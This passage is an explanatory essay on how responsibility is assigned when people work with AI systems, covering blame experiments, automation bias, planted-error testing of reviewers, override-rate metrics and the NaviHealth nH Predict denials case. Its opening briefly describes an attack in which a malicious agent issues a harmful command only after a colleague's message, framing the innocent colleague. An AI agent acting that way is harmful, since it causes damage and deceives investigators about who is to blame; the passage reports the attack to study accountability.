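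Even a perfect replay can lead an investigator to blame the wrong party. Du and Chen describe an attack in which a malicious agent issues a harmful command only if it has received a message from a particular colleague, and otherwise behaves well. Without that message the harm would not have happened, so the innocent colleague receives a degree of responsibility of 1. To prevent this, Du and Chen find a party culpable only if it both caused the harm and breached a duty.

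### Whether people reason this way

Several experiments have compared counterfactual measures with people's judgments. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 participants 16 simulated commutes in which a person and an AI shared the driving and arrived late. Midway through each commute, the person had to decide who would drive the rest of the route. The commutes came in pairs that looked the same except for a traffic spot, which determined whether the car would have arrived on time had the person made the opposite decision.

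This hidden alternative affected how much responsibility participants assigned to the human driver, as the researchers' counterfactual model predicted. Participants' judgments of the AI matched a simpler model based on how much it had actually contributed. People may therefore apply something like the but-for test to a human but not to an AI, though a study of 50 people watching cars on a grid is weak evidence for that.

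In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues also combine causal attributions with what an action suggests about the person who took it.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about counterfactuals and blame separately. In one scenario, a user tells an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does. Participants thought the loss would have been about equally unlikely without the user (24 out of 100) and without the AI (22), so both were but-for causes to a similar degree. But they rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI instructed the person to do the hacking, the counterfactual ratings were again similar and the person again got far more of the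 blame.

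## Asking people who was responsible

Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a person far more than an AI, although they thought both had made about the same difference to the outcome. Researchers can collect judgments like these about almost any decision, because they need only a description of what happened and people to read it, not a log, a first judgment or a right answer. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), participants read about a bank's loan team.

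### An employee, a partner and a slider

Nyilasy and colleagues ran four online experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read that an employee of "Bank X" was working with either an AI system or a second employee. The pair checked loan applications against documents such as payslips and decided how much to lend. An audit later found that the team had made a mistake, but participants did not learn which member had made it.

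Participants then used a slider to divide responsibility between the employee and the partner, from 0 (all on the partner) to 100 (all on the employee). Some participants imagined being the employee, while others judged somebody else. The last column gives the effect size d, the difference between the two scores divided by the typical spread of the answers.

| Experiment | Mistake | Employee | Score with AI partner | Score with human partner | d |
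|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people) | Falsified financial information | Somebody else | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Somebody else | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Loans too large to repay | Participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | Discriminatory lending | Somebody else | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
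| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The paper gives the 64.6 as 65.6 in one place, but the lower figure fits its other results.

In every comparison, participants assigned the employee more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the experiments (publish their plans in advance), but a result that appears four times is unlikely to be a fluke.

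They emphasise that people blamed themselves even though they could have blamed an AI. That slightly overstates the result of the first experiment, where 47.8 is practically an even split. Participants in that experiment shifted some of the blame onto a human colleague but not onto an AI. In the third and fourth experiments, participants took more than half of the blame.

People also disagreed more about the AI. For the falsified information, the standard deviation of the scores was about 11 points with a human partner and 23 with an AI. Most people split the responsibility roughly evenly between two employees, but there was no similar consensus about an employee and an AI, so the average of 65 represents few people's opinions.

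### Three questions in one score

Participants in the first experiment judged only who was more responsible. The other experiments averaged participants' ratings on three sliders: whom the outcome primarily depended on, who was most responsible for it, and who should take most of the punishment.

The question about dependence concerns causal responsibility. An AI can't lose its job or pay a fine, so when the question is about punishment, it is hard to name anyone but the employee. "Most responsible" could refer to causation, punishment or the employee's duties. None of the three questions covers what the employee could have done instead, which the formal degree of blameworthiness depends on.

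An average of 65 could mean that people answered 65 to every question, or that they answered 50 for dependence, 60 for responsibility and 85 for punishment. The second pattern would hardly be a bias, because it would mean people thought that the AI and the employee contributed equally, but that it makes sense to punish only the employee. Nyilasy and colleagues report the average of the three answers, but not the average for each question. They also report that the three answers were closely related, but people who score high on one question can tend to score high on the others even when the three averages differ. Their data are online, so somebody could calculate the separate averages fairly easily.

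### Autonomy or duty

Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as confined by its instructions and guardrails, and the employee as free to question or override it. To test this, they asked participants in the second experiment which team member had more independence and choice. The employee scored about 70 with an AI partner and 53 with a human one. In a statistical mediation analysis, this difference in perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI raised the employee's responsibility.

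They also tested two other explanations and found little support for either. The first was that working with an AI threatens people's self-worth, and they own up to mistakes to compensate. Participants in the third experiment did not feel significantly more threatened by an AI than by a colleague, and those who felt more threatened took less responsibility. The second was that people excuse the AI because they see it as having less of a mind. Participants in the fourth experiment rated the AI's mental abilities lower (3.6 out of 7, against 4.6 to 5.0 for a human), but these ratings did not predict how they divided responsibility.

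The test favoured autonomy somewhat. Participants rated autonomy on the same kind of slider as responsibility but rated self-worth and mental abilities on seven-point scales, and answers in the same format tend to correlate. They also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying the answer they had just given. A more convincing test, which Nyilasy and colleagues suggest as future work, would change how much freedom the AI has in the story and see whether participants assign blame differently.

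Nyilasy and colleagues don't test a simpler explanation. In the story, the employee is "responsible for assessing loan applications". Readers can assume that a human colleague has the same duty, but an AI has no duties. A reader who gave the employee a higher score for this reason would be describing role responsibility correctly. They say the answer should have been an even split, but this is true only if the question is about causal responsibility.

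### Losing a game with a robot

Participants in other experiments have judged failures that they experienced themselves. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 48 people in Japan who each played a game for money against a human, a robot and a computer. In each of ten rounds, both players chose either to ask for more or to give way. If only one asked for more, that player got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both asked, they each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, they got nothing.

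The partner always asked for more six times and gave way four times, in random order. The researchers had told participants, falsely, that people earned 500 yen on average. Under the game's rules, participants could earn more than that only by guessing all ten of the partner's choices, so nearly everyone was bound to be disappointed. Participants then rated how much they and their partner had each caused the low reward, and how responsible each was for it, on separate scales from 1 to 7.

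| Partner | Cause: partner | Cause: self | Responsibility: partner | Responsibility: self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.08 | 4.13 | 3.42 | 4.17 |
| Robot | 3.42 | 4.67 | 3.02 | 4.33 |
| Computer | 3.42 | 4.35 | 3.10 | 3.88 |

The overall test showed no significant difference between the three partners for either cause (p = 0.09) or responsibility (p = 0.51). But when Kawai and colleagues compared the human and the robot directly, participants attributed the cause more to themselves, relative to their partner, when they had played the robot (p = 0.005). This difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Kawai and colleagues seem to have run the overall test as if each participant's three ratings came from different people, which makes the test less sensitive and may partly explain why the two results differ. Still, a single comparison among 48 people is limited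 evidence.

The contrast is in the same direction as in the bank experiments, but only for cause. Averaging cause and responsibility into one score would have hidden this.

The ratings also had no significant correlation with how much money either player had won. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a weak relationship, but it gives no sign that participants based their ratings on what had happened. The questionnaire also didn't mention the researchers, who were arguably most responsible for the disappointment because they had invented the 500 yen.

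An AI's appearance can change how much people blame themselves. Matsui and Koike (2021), in *Who Is to Blame?*, had 319 people identify sounds with a virtual agent that looked like a human, a robot, a dog or an angel, or had no appearance. The game was rigged to end in failure after three rounds with every agent, and the agent then announced that one of the two players had made a mistake. Participants rated their own responsibility at 37 out of 100 with the robot and 53 with the angel, a larger gap than any in the bank experiments. How much they blamed the agent did not differ significantly with its appearance.

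In the sound game, people blamed themselves less when the agent was pictured as a robot than when it was pictured as an angel, whereas in the money game they blamed themselves more with a physical robot than with a real person. The games made different comparisons, but their results still don't provide a general rule about how people share blame with machines.

People may also behave differently when they have something to gain. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided money with somebody else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved the AI gave away less, and people who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. This suggests that some people use an AI to feel less responsible for being selfish. The bank employee in an imagined story has no such temptation, and a participant who accepts 56 per cent of the blame doesn't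 risk dismissal. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only what people said, not whether they would report an error or accept a punishment.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. She argued that responsibility may fall on a person who had only limited control over the system. Her term refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

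The bank experiments support part of this. People assign more responsibility to an employee who works with an AI than to one who works with a colleague, even without evidence that the employee did anything wrong. But Elish's idea also requires the person to have had little control, and the stories don't specify how much the employee had. If she could have stopped the loan with one click, the extra blame may be fair. The experiments also can't show that blame moved away from the company that built the AI, because participants had no way to blame it.

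The dairy in Israel comes closer, because managers there held an operator responsible even though the operator could do no better than obey the alerts, but that evidence is anecdotal. Elish's accidents are real cases, but accidents that make headlines can't show how often operators are blamed this way. A better test would describe the same bad loan to everyone, vary whether the officer could have detected and stopped it, and let people blame the bank and the software company too. If the officer's share of the blame stayed high when she had no real control, that would be good evidence for a moral crumple zone.

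### The feeling of being in control

Researchers can also ask the people doing the work whether they felt in control. Psychologists call this the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews how automation affects it. In one flight simulator experiment, participants rated how much they felt they had caused a manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft. Their ratings fell as the autopilot did more.

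The feeling of control also depends on how well things go, so it is an imperfect measure of who decided what. In another experiment, people moved a dot on a screen. When the controls were slow to respond, they felt more in control if the computer ignored their wrong commands than if it obeyed every command. Pagliari and colleagues describe a similar experiment in which the feeling persisted even after the researchers told participants that the computer was responsible for the improvement. A loan officer with an excellent model might therefore feel more in control as her actual influence shrank. The students who sorted rectangles could at least tell in which condition they had contributed more.

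Some researchers try to avoid self-reports by measuring how long the gap between an action and its effect seems. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original procedure. Participants watch a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds, and report where it was when they pressed a key or heard a tone. In some trials only one of these happens. In others, the key press causes the tone about a quarter of a second later, and people typically report a later press and an earlier tone than when each happens alone. For example, if they report the press 20 milliseconds too late and the tone 50 milliseconds too early, they place the two events 180 milliseconds apart instead of 250. This effect is called intentional binding, and many researchers treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

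It is doubtful that the compression measures this. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, found that it did not correlate significantly with people's reports of agency, or with another indirect measure based on how intense the tone seemed. According to *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, more recent studies have found comparable compression without intended action. The compression may instead reflect a belief that one event caused the other. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* mentions an experiment in which the effect disappeared when people believed the two events had no causal connection.

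The method is also unsuitable for most decisions that people have to answer for, because it needs an effect within a fraction of a second. A borrower may default years after the officer approved the loan.

### What a blame score can predict

A slider between two parties can't record how much blame people assign in total. Carro and Lagnado used separate scales, and the ratings of 87 for the user and 47 for the AI add up to 134. If people kept the same proportions on a slider, the user would get 65 and the AI 35. Someone who thought neither was much to blame, and rated them 26 and 14, would also give the user 65 on a slider. Matsui and Koike told participants that their two ratings didn't have to add up to 100, and the group averages added up to between 87 and 94.

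The slider also lets participants assign responsibility only to the employee and her partner. Nyilasy and colleagues open their paper with an imagined lending scandal in which the loan officer says she followed the workflow and the software vendor says its model only made recommendations, but their participants could not assign any responsibility to a vendor. A participant who mainly blamed the bank for buying a bad model still had to answer in terms of those two.

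Suppose a panel reads that the officer and the model got 20 of the hundred loans wrong, and gives the officer an average score of 65. Someone who mistook this for a share of the errors would assign 13 to the officer and 7 to the model. Under the Shapley value, the officer's share was 7 and the model's was 13. The panel would also have no reason to give a different score to an officer who accepted every recommendation unread, since her team would also have made 20 errors. The score might change if the panel could see the officer's first judgments, but then the bank would already have better evidence than the score of who decided what.

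The panel's score can still help the bank predict whom customers or journalists will blame, if the panel resembles them and the description resembles what they will read. If the bank expects them to blame the officer, it can set out beforehand what she is allowed to override and when she should refer a case to someone else. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend this kind of clarity so that the responsibility people perceive matches the control employees have.

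## Testing whether reviewers check the AI's work

To find out whether the officer examined the files before signing, the bank could look at her verification behaviour, which is what she does to check the model's advice before accepting it. For example, she might open the applicant's payslips. The bank could also slip some wrong recommendations into her queue and see whether she catches them.

### Telling people that they are responsible

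*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people check an AI more carefully after reading that they are responsible for the decision. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, acted as recruiters. They chose five of ten applicants to head a marketing department, then five of ten to manage a branch of a psychosocial facility, with at most ten minutes for each choice. A dashboard showed a rating for every applicant. Participants could also open each applicant's profile, more detailed pages on education, abilities and personality, and a chatbot interview transcript.

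The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it didn't recognise an academic title. Reviewers could find these errors only by opening the profiles.

All participants read the same basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems had made errors, so they should check all relevant information. Another group read that EU data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards. Software recorded the time they spent, their clicks and the pages they opened.

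| Average per participant | Basic description | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first task | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second task | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds on profiles, first task | 234 | 121 | 207 |
| Seconds on profiles, second task | 285 | 244 | 269 |
| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), first task | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
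| Suitable applicants chosen (of 5), second task | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

The people who had read about their responsibility did not check significantly more than the control group, and they did not choose better applicants. The warning about errors significantly raised 4 of the 18 indicators of checking, but it didn't improve the choices either. The choices had little room to improve, since every group already averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five.

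A questionnaire alone would have given a different impression from the logs. The responsibility group agreed more than the control group that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.5 out of 5, against 2.6), but the logs showed no clear difference in checking.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. In the first task, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of responsibility ran from about 4 fewer detail pages opened to 8 more. The control group opened about 8, so the instruction could have halved the checking or doubled it.

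### Whether the measure should have moved

The result matters for construct validity because we would expect a measure of an officer's accountability, or even of a precondition for it, to change when she has to answer for her decisions. Clicks and page counts didn't clearly change here. They may be poor measures of checking, or being answerable may not make people check more. The instruction may also have been too weak. Participants expected questions, but they didn't know who would judge their answers or what would happen if the answers were bad, so there was hardly a forum in Bovens's sense.

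A clear rise in the number of pages opened wouldn't have shown that officers were checking the AI's work, because an officer who knows that a committee will read the log can open every page just to look careful. The evidence would be more convincing if people who had to answer for their decisions also caught more of the AI's errors.

Earlier experiments on accountability had mixed results. According to Kupfer and colleagues, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people in flight simulations checked the automation more and made better decisions when they were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights, imposing accountability made no significant difference to performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did better, whether or not accountability had been imposed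 on them. That feeling wasn't randomly assigned, so conscientious pilots may have been more likely both to feel accountable and to perform well.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people do better when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible for the outcome. This doesn't fit the evidence very well. Making people responsible for their overall performance, which is an outcome, worked in the flight simulations, and Kupfer and colleagues' own participants expected to explain their reasoning but still didn't check more. They also suggest that people in an experiment expect to be evaluated whatever the instructions say, so even the control group felt somewhat answerable. This seems more plausible to me. If so, laboratory experiments will tend to underestimate the effect of accountability at work.

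### Looking without noticing

The times and page counts in the table also conflict. In the first task, the people warned about errors opened nearly twice as many detail pages as the control group but spent about half as long on the profiles. A bank would conclude that the warning had made people careless if it measured time, but more careful if it counted pages. The difference in time was not statistically significant and may be noise, but it contradicts the paper's remark that all the indicators tended to rise.

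People who opened more detail pages tended to choose more suitable applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 in the first task and 0.34 in the second. But page counts can't establish whether someone read the evidence on the screen.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, show how much a record of what reviewers opened can miss. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and the students could check each diagnosis by clicking to reveal hidden gauges. Eventually the aid gave a wrong diagnosis that the gauges plainly contradicted. In the first experiment, 18 students followed it. Seven of them had skipped some of the necessary gauges, but the other 11 had opened all of them.

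The students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on the gauges that contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent no longer on those gauges than when the aid was right. A log of the time spent on each piece of evidence could therefore be more useful than a log of total time, because it can show whether a reviewer slows down when the evidence contradicts the AI.

The researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students to find out what they had taken in. They stopped the simulation right after each student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the gauges had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six hadn't opened everything they needed. Four of the other five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen, and three of those four reported a normal nitrogen flow when it was far too low. Only one student knew what all the gauges showed and still followed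 the aid. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

A bank could occasionally do the same by asking an officer, right after she signs, what income the payslips showed. If it asked often, officers would find it tiresome and would soon learn to memorise the income. But the bank would learn more about an officer's checking from a few such questions than from a complete record of her clicks.

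### Planting errors and counting the catches

Most of these experiments also used planted errors, which give a more direct measure. Somebody inserts recommendations they know are wrong, and the detection rate is the share the reviewer rejects.

Skitka's NASA-funded report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 40 students used an automated aid while monitoring gauges and a map in a simple flight task. Out of 100 events, the aid gave a wrong instruction in six and failed to alert the students in another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On average they still followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, detecting about 35 per cent of them. They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94 per cent.

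They also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18. A bank that plants only wrong recommendations would not detect this kind of failure, so it should also plant files in which the model does not flag a problem, such as an obviously altered payslip.

Airports routinely use planted errors, though their screeners check bags rather than an AI's advice. Software projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage, and screeners find out afterwards whether they spotted the threat. Screeners at one European airport detected 88 per cent of the projected threats, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before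 they can screen again.

Like RSR, a detection rate means little on its own, so the bank also needs the false-alarm rate, which here is the same as the under-reliance rate. If we treat the model's 20 mistakes in the hundred loans as planted errors, the officer's detection rate is 20 per cent and her false-alarm rate is 5 per cent.

Combining the two rates into one score is risky. Calculated from these two rates, the officer's d′ is about 0.8, which suggests some ability to spot the model's errors. But Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that d′ fell when they told screeners to be more suspicious, although this shouldn't have changed the screeners' ability. They recommend also calculating a measure that gives false alarms a different weight, s:

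dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(detection rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

With s at 0.5, the value suggested for X-ray images, the officer's dₐ is almost exactly 0, which indicates no ability. Nobody knows which value of s suits loans, so the bank should report the two rates separately.

### How many planted errors are enough

Twenty errors are too few to judge an individual. With 4 caught out of 20, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the officer's detection rate runs from about 8 to 42 per cent. The number of planted errors, n, that the bank needs for a margin of error m is approximately:

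n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here p is the detection rate the bank expects. If it has no idea, 50 per cent is the cautious choice because it gives the largest n. For a margin of 10 percentage points either way:

n = 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 97

If one file in 50 contains a planted error, the officer has to review 4,850 files before the bank has its estimate. At 20 files a day, that takes about a year of working days. The bank would need only 41 planted errors if it expected a rate like the airport's 88 per cent, but it is worried about officers who catch a smaller share. Pooling the results of many officers is much quicker and may be enough to judge whether the review step works at all, but it wouldn't be fair to hold the pooled figure against any one officer.

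The bank has plenty of ordinary files for measuring the false-alarm rate, but it doesn't know which of the model's recommendations on them are right. It would have to include some files that experts had already settled.

### An AI that gets steadily worse

A planted error tests whether a reviewer catches a single mistake. Reviewers may also need to notice that the whole system has gone wrong. A November 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* tested this with 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with help from an AI assistant. The researchers lowered the assistant's reliability from 90 per cent to 60, then 50, then 0.

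Neely (2026) reports in a blog post, *A human in the loop is not a control*, that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. All the figures here come from his short summary, so anyone relying on them should check them against the paper. In the last block every piece of advice was wrong, so a physician could answer correctly only by rejecting it. An accuracy of about 58 per cent therefore means that they rejected the advice at least that often. Yet only 12.5 per cent of them volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly. It seems that people can repeatedly overrule an AI without concluding that it is broken, or at least without telling anyone.

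The last block also deliberately mismatched what physicians heard and saw, which may have made the cases harder, so some of the drop in accuracy might have happened without any AI. The general result isn't unusual, though. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes another experiment, in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent. Adding explanations raised it to 63.9 per cent, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

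One group of physicians in the heart-sound study made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In the last block they did worse (52 per cent) than the group that saw the AI's judgment first (65 per cent). This is surprising, because several experiments have found that deciding first reduces over-reliance, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. With so few physicians in each group, the gap could be due to chance. I wouldn't abandon the practice because of this result, but a bank that introduces it should test whether its officers then catch more errors.

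A credit model is more likely to slip from 98 to 94 per cent accuracy as the economy changes than to fall from 90 to 0 in an afternoon. An officer who recognised every mistake would then see about six in a hundred files instead of two. According to Neely, the researchers think organisations should monitor patterns across thousands of decisions, since no single reviewer can see them.

### How planted errors change the reviewer

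Planted errors have an advantage over most laboratory tests because the reviewer doesn't know which file is the test. But she will usually find out afterwards, and this changes how she works. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 9 of 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of 44 who had seen it fail once. The students who had seen a failure also kept checking more thoroughly after their trust in the aid had largely recovered.

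This makes planted errors good training, and Kupfer and colleagues recommend them for that purpose. It also makes the first planted error the best evidence of how an officer normally works, which can be collected only once per officer. Even that evidence may be optimistic, because Manzey and colleagues had only hours to produce a habit that takes months or years to develop at work.

How often errors are planted also affects the results. Several experiments reviewed by Sterchi and colleagues found that people tend to miss more threats in X-ray images when threats are rare. If the model is wrong in one file out of 50 but the bank plants errors in one out of ten, the officer will probably become more suspicious of every file and catch a larger share of errors than she would in an ordinary month.

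Planted errors can also look artificial. When 51 airport screeners rated 600 projected threats, they thought 34 per cent contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for those inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might learn to look for the artefacts instead of the weapons.

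An error invented to test loan reviewers could be easy to recognise, for example if the income on the form is ten times the income on the payslip. It could also be harder to spot than any mistake the model really makes. A bank might do better to reuse the model's past mistakes with the names changed, but it knows only about the mistakes that somebody noticed. Those are probably the easier ones, and they include hardly any wrongful refusals.

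## Approval and override rates in real organisations

Planting errors takes effort, so most organisations will rely on figures their software already records, such as how often reviewers accept the AI's recommendations. The bank could calculate its officer's override rate every Friday without setting up a test. Managers can also easily turn such a figure into a performance target, and the largest US health insurer reportedly did something similar.

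### Four figures from an ordinary log

The approval rate is the share of the AI's recommendations that reviewers accept, and the override rate is the share of final decisions that differ from the recommendation. The edit rate is the share of outputs, such as letters or code, that reviewers change before accepting. Time per decision is how long a reviewer takes to decide a case after opening it.

| Figure | In the hundred loans | What the figure alone can't distinguish |
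|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 92% | Agreeing after a careful check, and agreeing without reading |
| Override rate | 8% | Correcting the model's mistake, and making a new one |
| Edit rate | 8% of letters | Correcting an income figure, and moving a comma |
| Time per decision | Not recorded | Studying the file, and leaving it open over lunch |

"Approval rate" is especially confusing at a bank. The officer approved 50 per cent of the applicants and 92 per cent of the recommendations, and signed 100 per cent of the decisions. Banks can also classify the same decision differently. If the model recommends a loan of €20,000 and the officer grants €5,000, one bank might record an approval, another an edit and a third an override.

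Half of the officer's 8 overrides were mistakes. A higher override rate could mean better or worse review, since someone who overrides 20 of this model's recommendations can get from 60 to 100 loans right. The share of overrides that are correct would be more useful, but the bank can calculate it only for the 4 overrides in which the officer approved someone the model recommended refusing.

Averages can hide how reviewers spend their time. An officer who spends 5 seconds on each of 98 files and half an hour on each of the other two averages 41 seconds per file, though no file took close to that long. Very short times are more informative than long ones, because nobody can read a file in a second. In a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, patients allege that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty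 Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that in October 2026 the patients asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members. If the allegation is true, the doctors can't have examined each claim. Cigna could still argue that some claims fail under a simple rule that requires no medical judgment, but then the doctors would only have signed denials that the rule had already determined.

### A target of one per cent

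A tool called nH Predict estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. It compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar people in a database of 6 million earlier patients, and produces a target discharge date. NaviHealth, the company behind it, manages these stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US public insurance scheme for older people. UnitedHealth Group bought NaviHealth in 2020.

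Ross and Herman (2023), reporting for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set performance goals for NaviHealth's case managers. A case manager runs a tool that estimates the length of a patient's stay, gathers the medical records, and either argues for more days or recommends that payment stop. A physician then makes the final decision. In 2022, the goal was to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the tool's estimate. In 2023, NaviHealth narrowed the margin to less than 1 per cent.

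The percentage applies to a case manager's patients as a group, so the target works like a budget. If the tool allots ten patients 100 days in total, they can stay for 101. A case manager whose ten patients were allotted ten days each would meet the target if five stayed for 5 days and five for 15, even though the tool was wrong about every patient. But once the spare day is used, a case manager who wants three more days for one patient has to cut three days from the others' stays.

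The 2023 goal also counted "short stays", which include patients who soon go back to hospital. Under the calculation Ross and Herman describe, a patient allotted 15 days who returned to hospital after 5 would improve the case manager's figures by 10 days.

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, told reporters that NaviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including the one for length of stay, and for late paperwork. She and two anonymous former colleagues said that case managers did not always dare to request extensions, and that most of the requests they made failed.

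UnitedHealth disputes this account. It told STAT that physicians decide on denials using Medicare's criteria, and that it does not give employees incentives to deny care with the tool. A NaviHealth spokesperson said that the 1 per cent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that supervisors would look into the reasons if case managers missed it. The documents partly support this, since they show that a group of case managers exceeded the target in the summer of 2023, so it did not force complete agreement. The evidence that supervisors enforced the target harshly comes mainly from three people who had left the company. There is much better evidence that the target existed, because the company explained it instead of denying it.

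### When agreement earns a reward

If reviewers are free to disagree, a low override rate is at least weak evidence that the advice is good. But when their employer rewards agreement, they have a reason to follow even bad advice. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose the bank tells its loan officer to override no more than one recommendation in a hundred. She gives up seven of her eight overrides. The team now gets 81 loans right if the remaining override corrects a mistake and 79 if it doesn't, compared with 80 before. Agreement with the model rises from 92 to 99 per cent. A manager who saw only the agreement figures might conclude that the model had become far more accurate, when only the officer's behaviour had changed.

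A target can also affect the data used to judge the tool. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that length of stay is not a biological variable, because it also depends on factors like family support and whether patients can afford to pay for more days themselves. If a patient goes home on day 17 because payment stops that day, an estimate of 17 days will look correct in the records. If such stays later enter the database, they will shape the estimates for new patients. NaviHealth declined to describe the contents of its database in detail, so it is unclear whether this has happened.

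A second reviewer doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company's lawyers explain that its care coordinators may approve care but may not deny it. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators. About 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, review every case that might end in a denial. If these physicians confirmed nearly every proposed denial, they might be approving denials without properly reviewing them, or coordinators might be referring only clear cases for denial.

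The physicians sometimes overruled coordinators. In 2021, employees complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations for continued care, and a supervisor replied that this reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A NaviHealth manager told STAT that the company was not aware of such complaints and that it trains physicians to read everything. A physician who rejected a recommendation to keep a patient past the tool's date overrode the coordinator but agreed with the tool. A company that counted such cases as overrides could report a high rate of human intervention even if every intervention returned the decision to the algorithm's estimate.

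### What successful appeals reveal

Another kind of override rate is the share of appealed denials that are reversed. The best-known figure about nH Predict, a "90 per cent error rate", comes from appeals. The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

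At these rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals would be 0.18 per cent of all denials, and nobody would have reconsidered the 99,800 denials that weren't appealed. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If so, fewer than 90 per cent of the other denials would be reversed on appeal. But some patients are too ill to appeal, however strong their case. The figures show that the process made mistakes, but we can infer almost nothing from them about its error rate.

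Figures for all Medicare Advantage requests for prior authorisation, whether or not an algorithm was involved, narrow the range a little. Insurers decided nearly 50 million requests in 2023 and denied 3.2 million, so they approved about 94 per cent. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, so at least one denial in eleven was reversed. For nursing-home requests that NaviHealth processed, the newsletter reports that federal investigators found that 97 per cent of appealed denials were reversed.

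### The lawsuit in 2026

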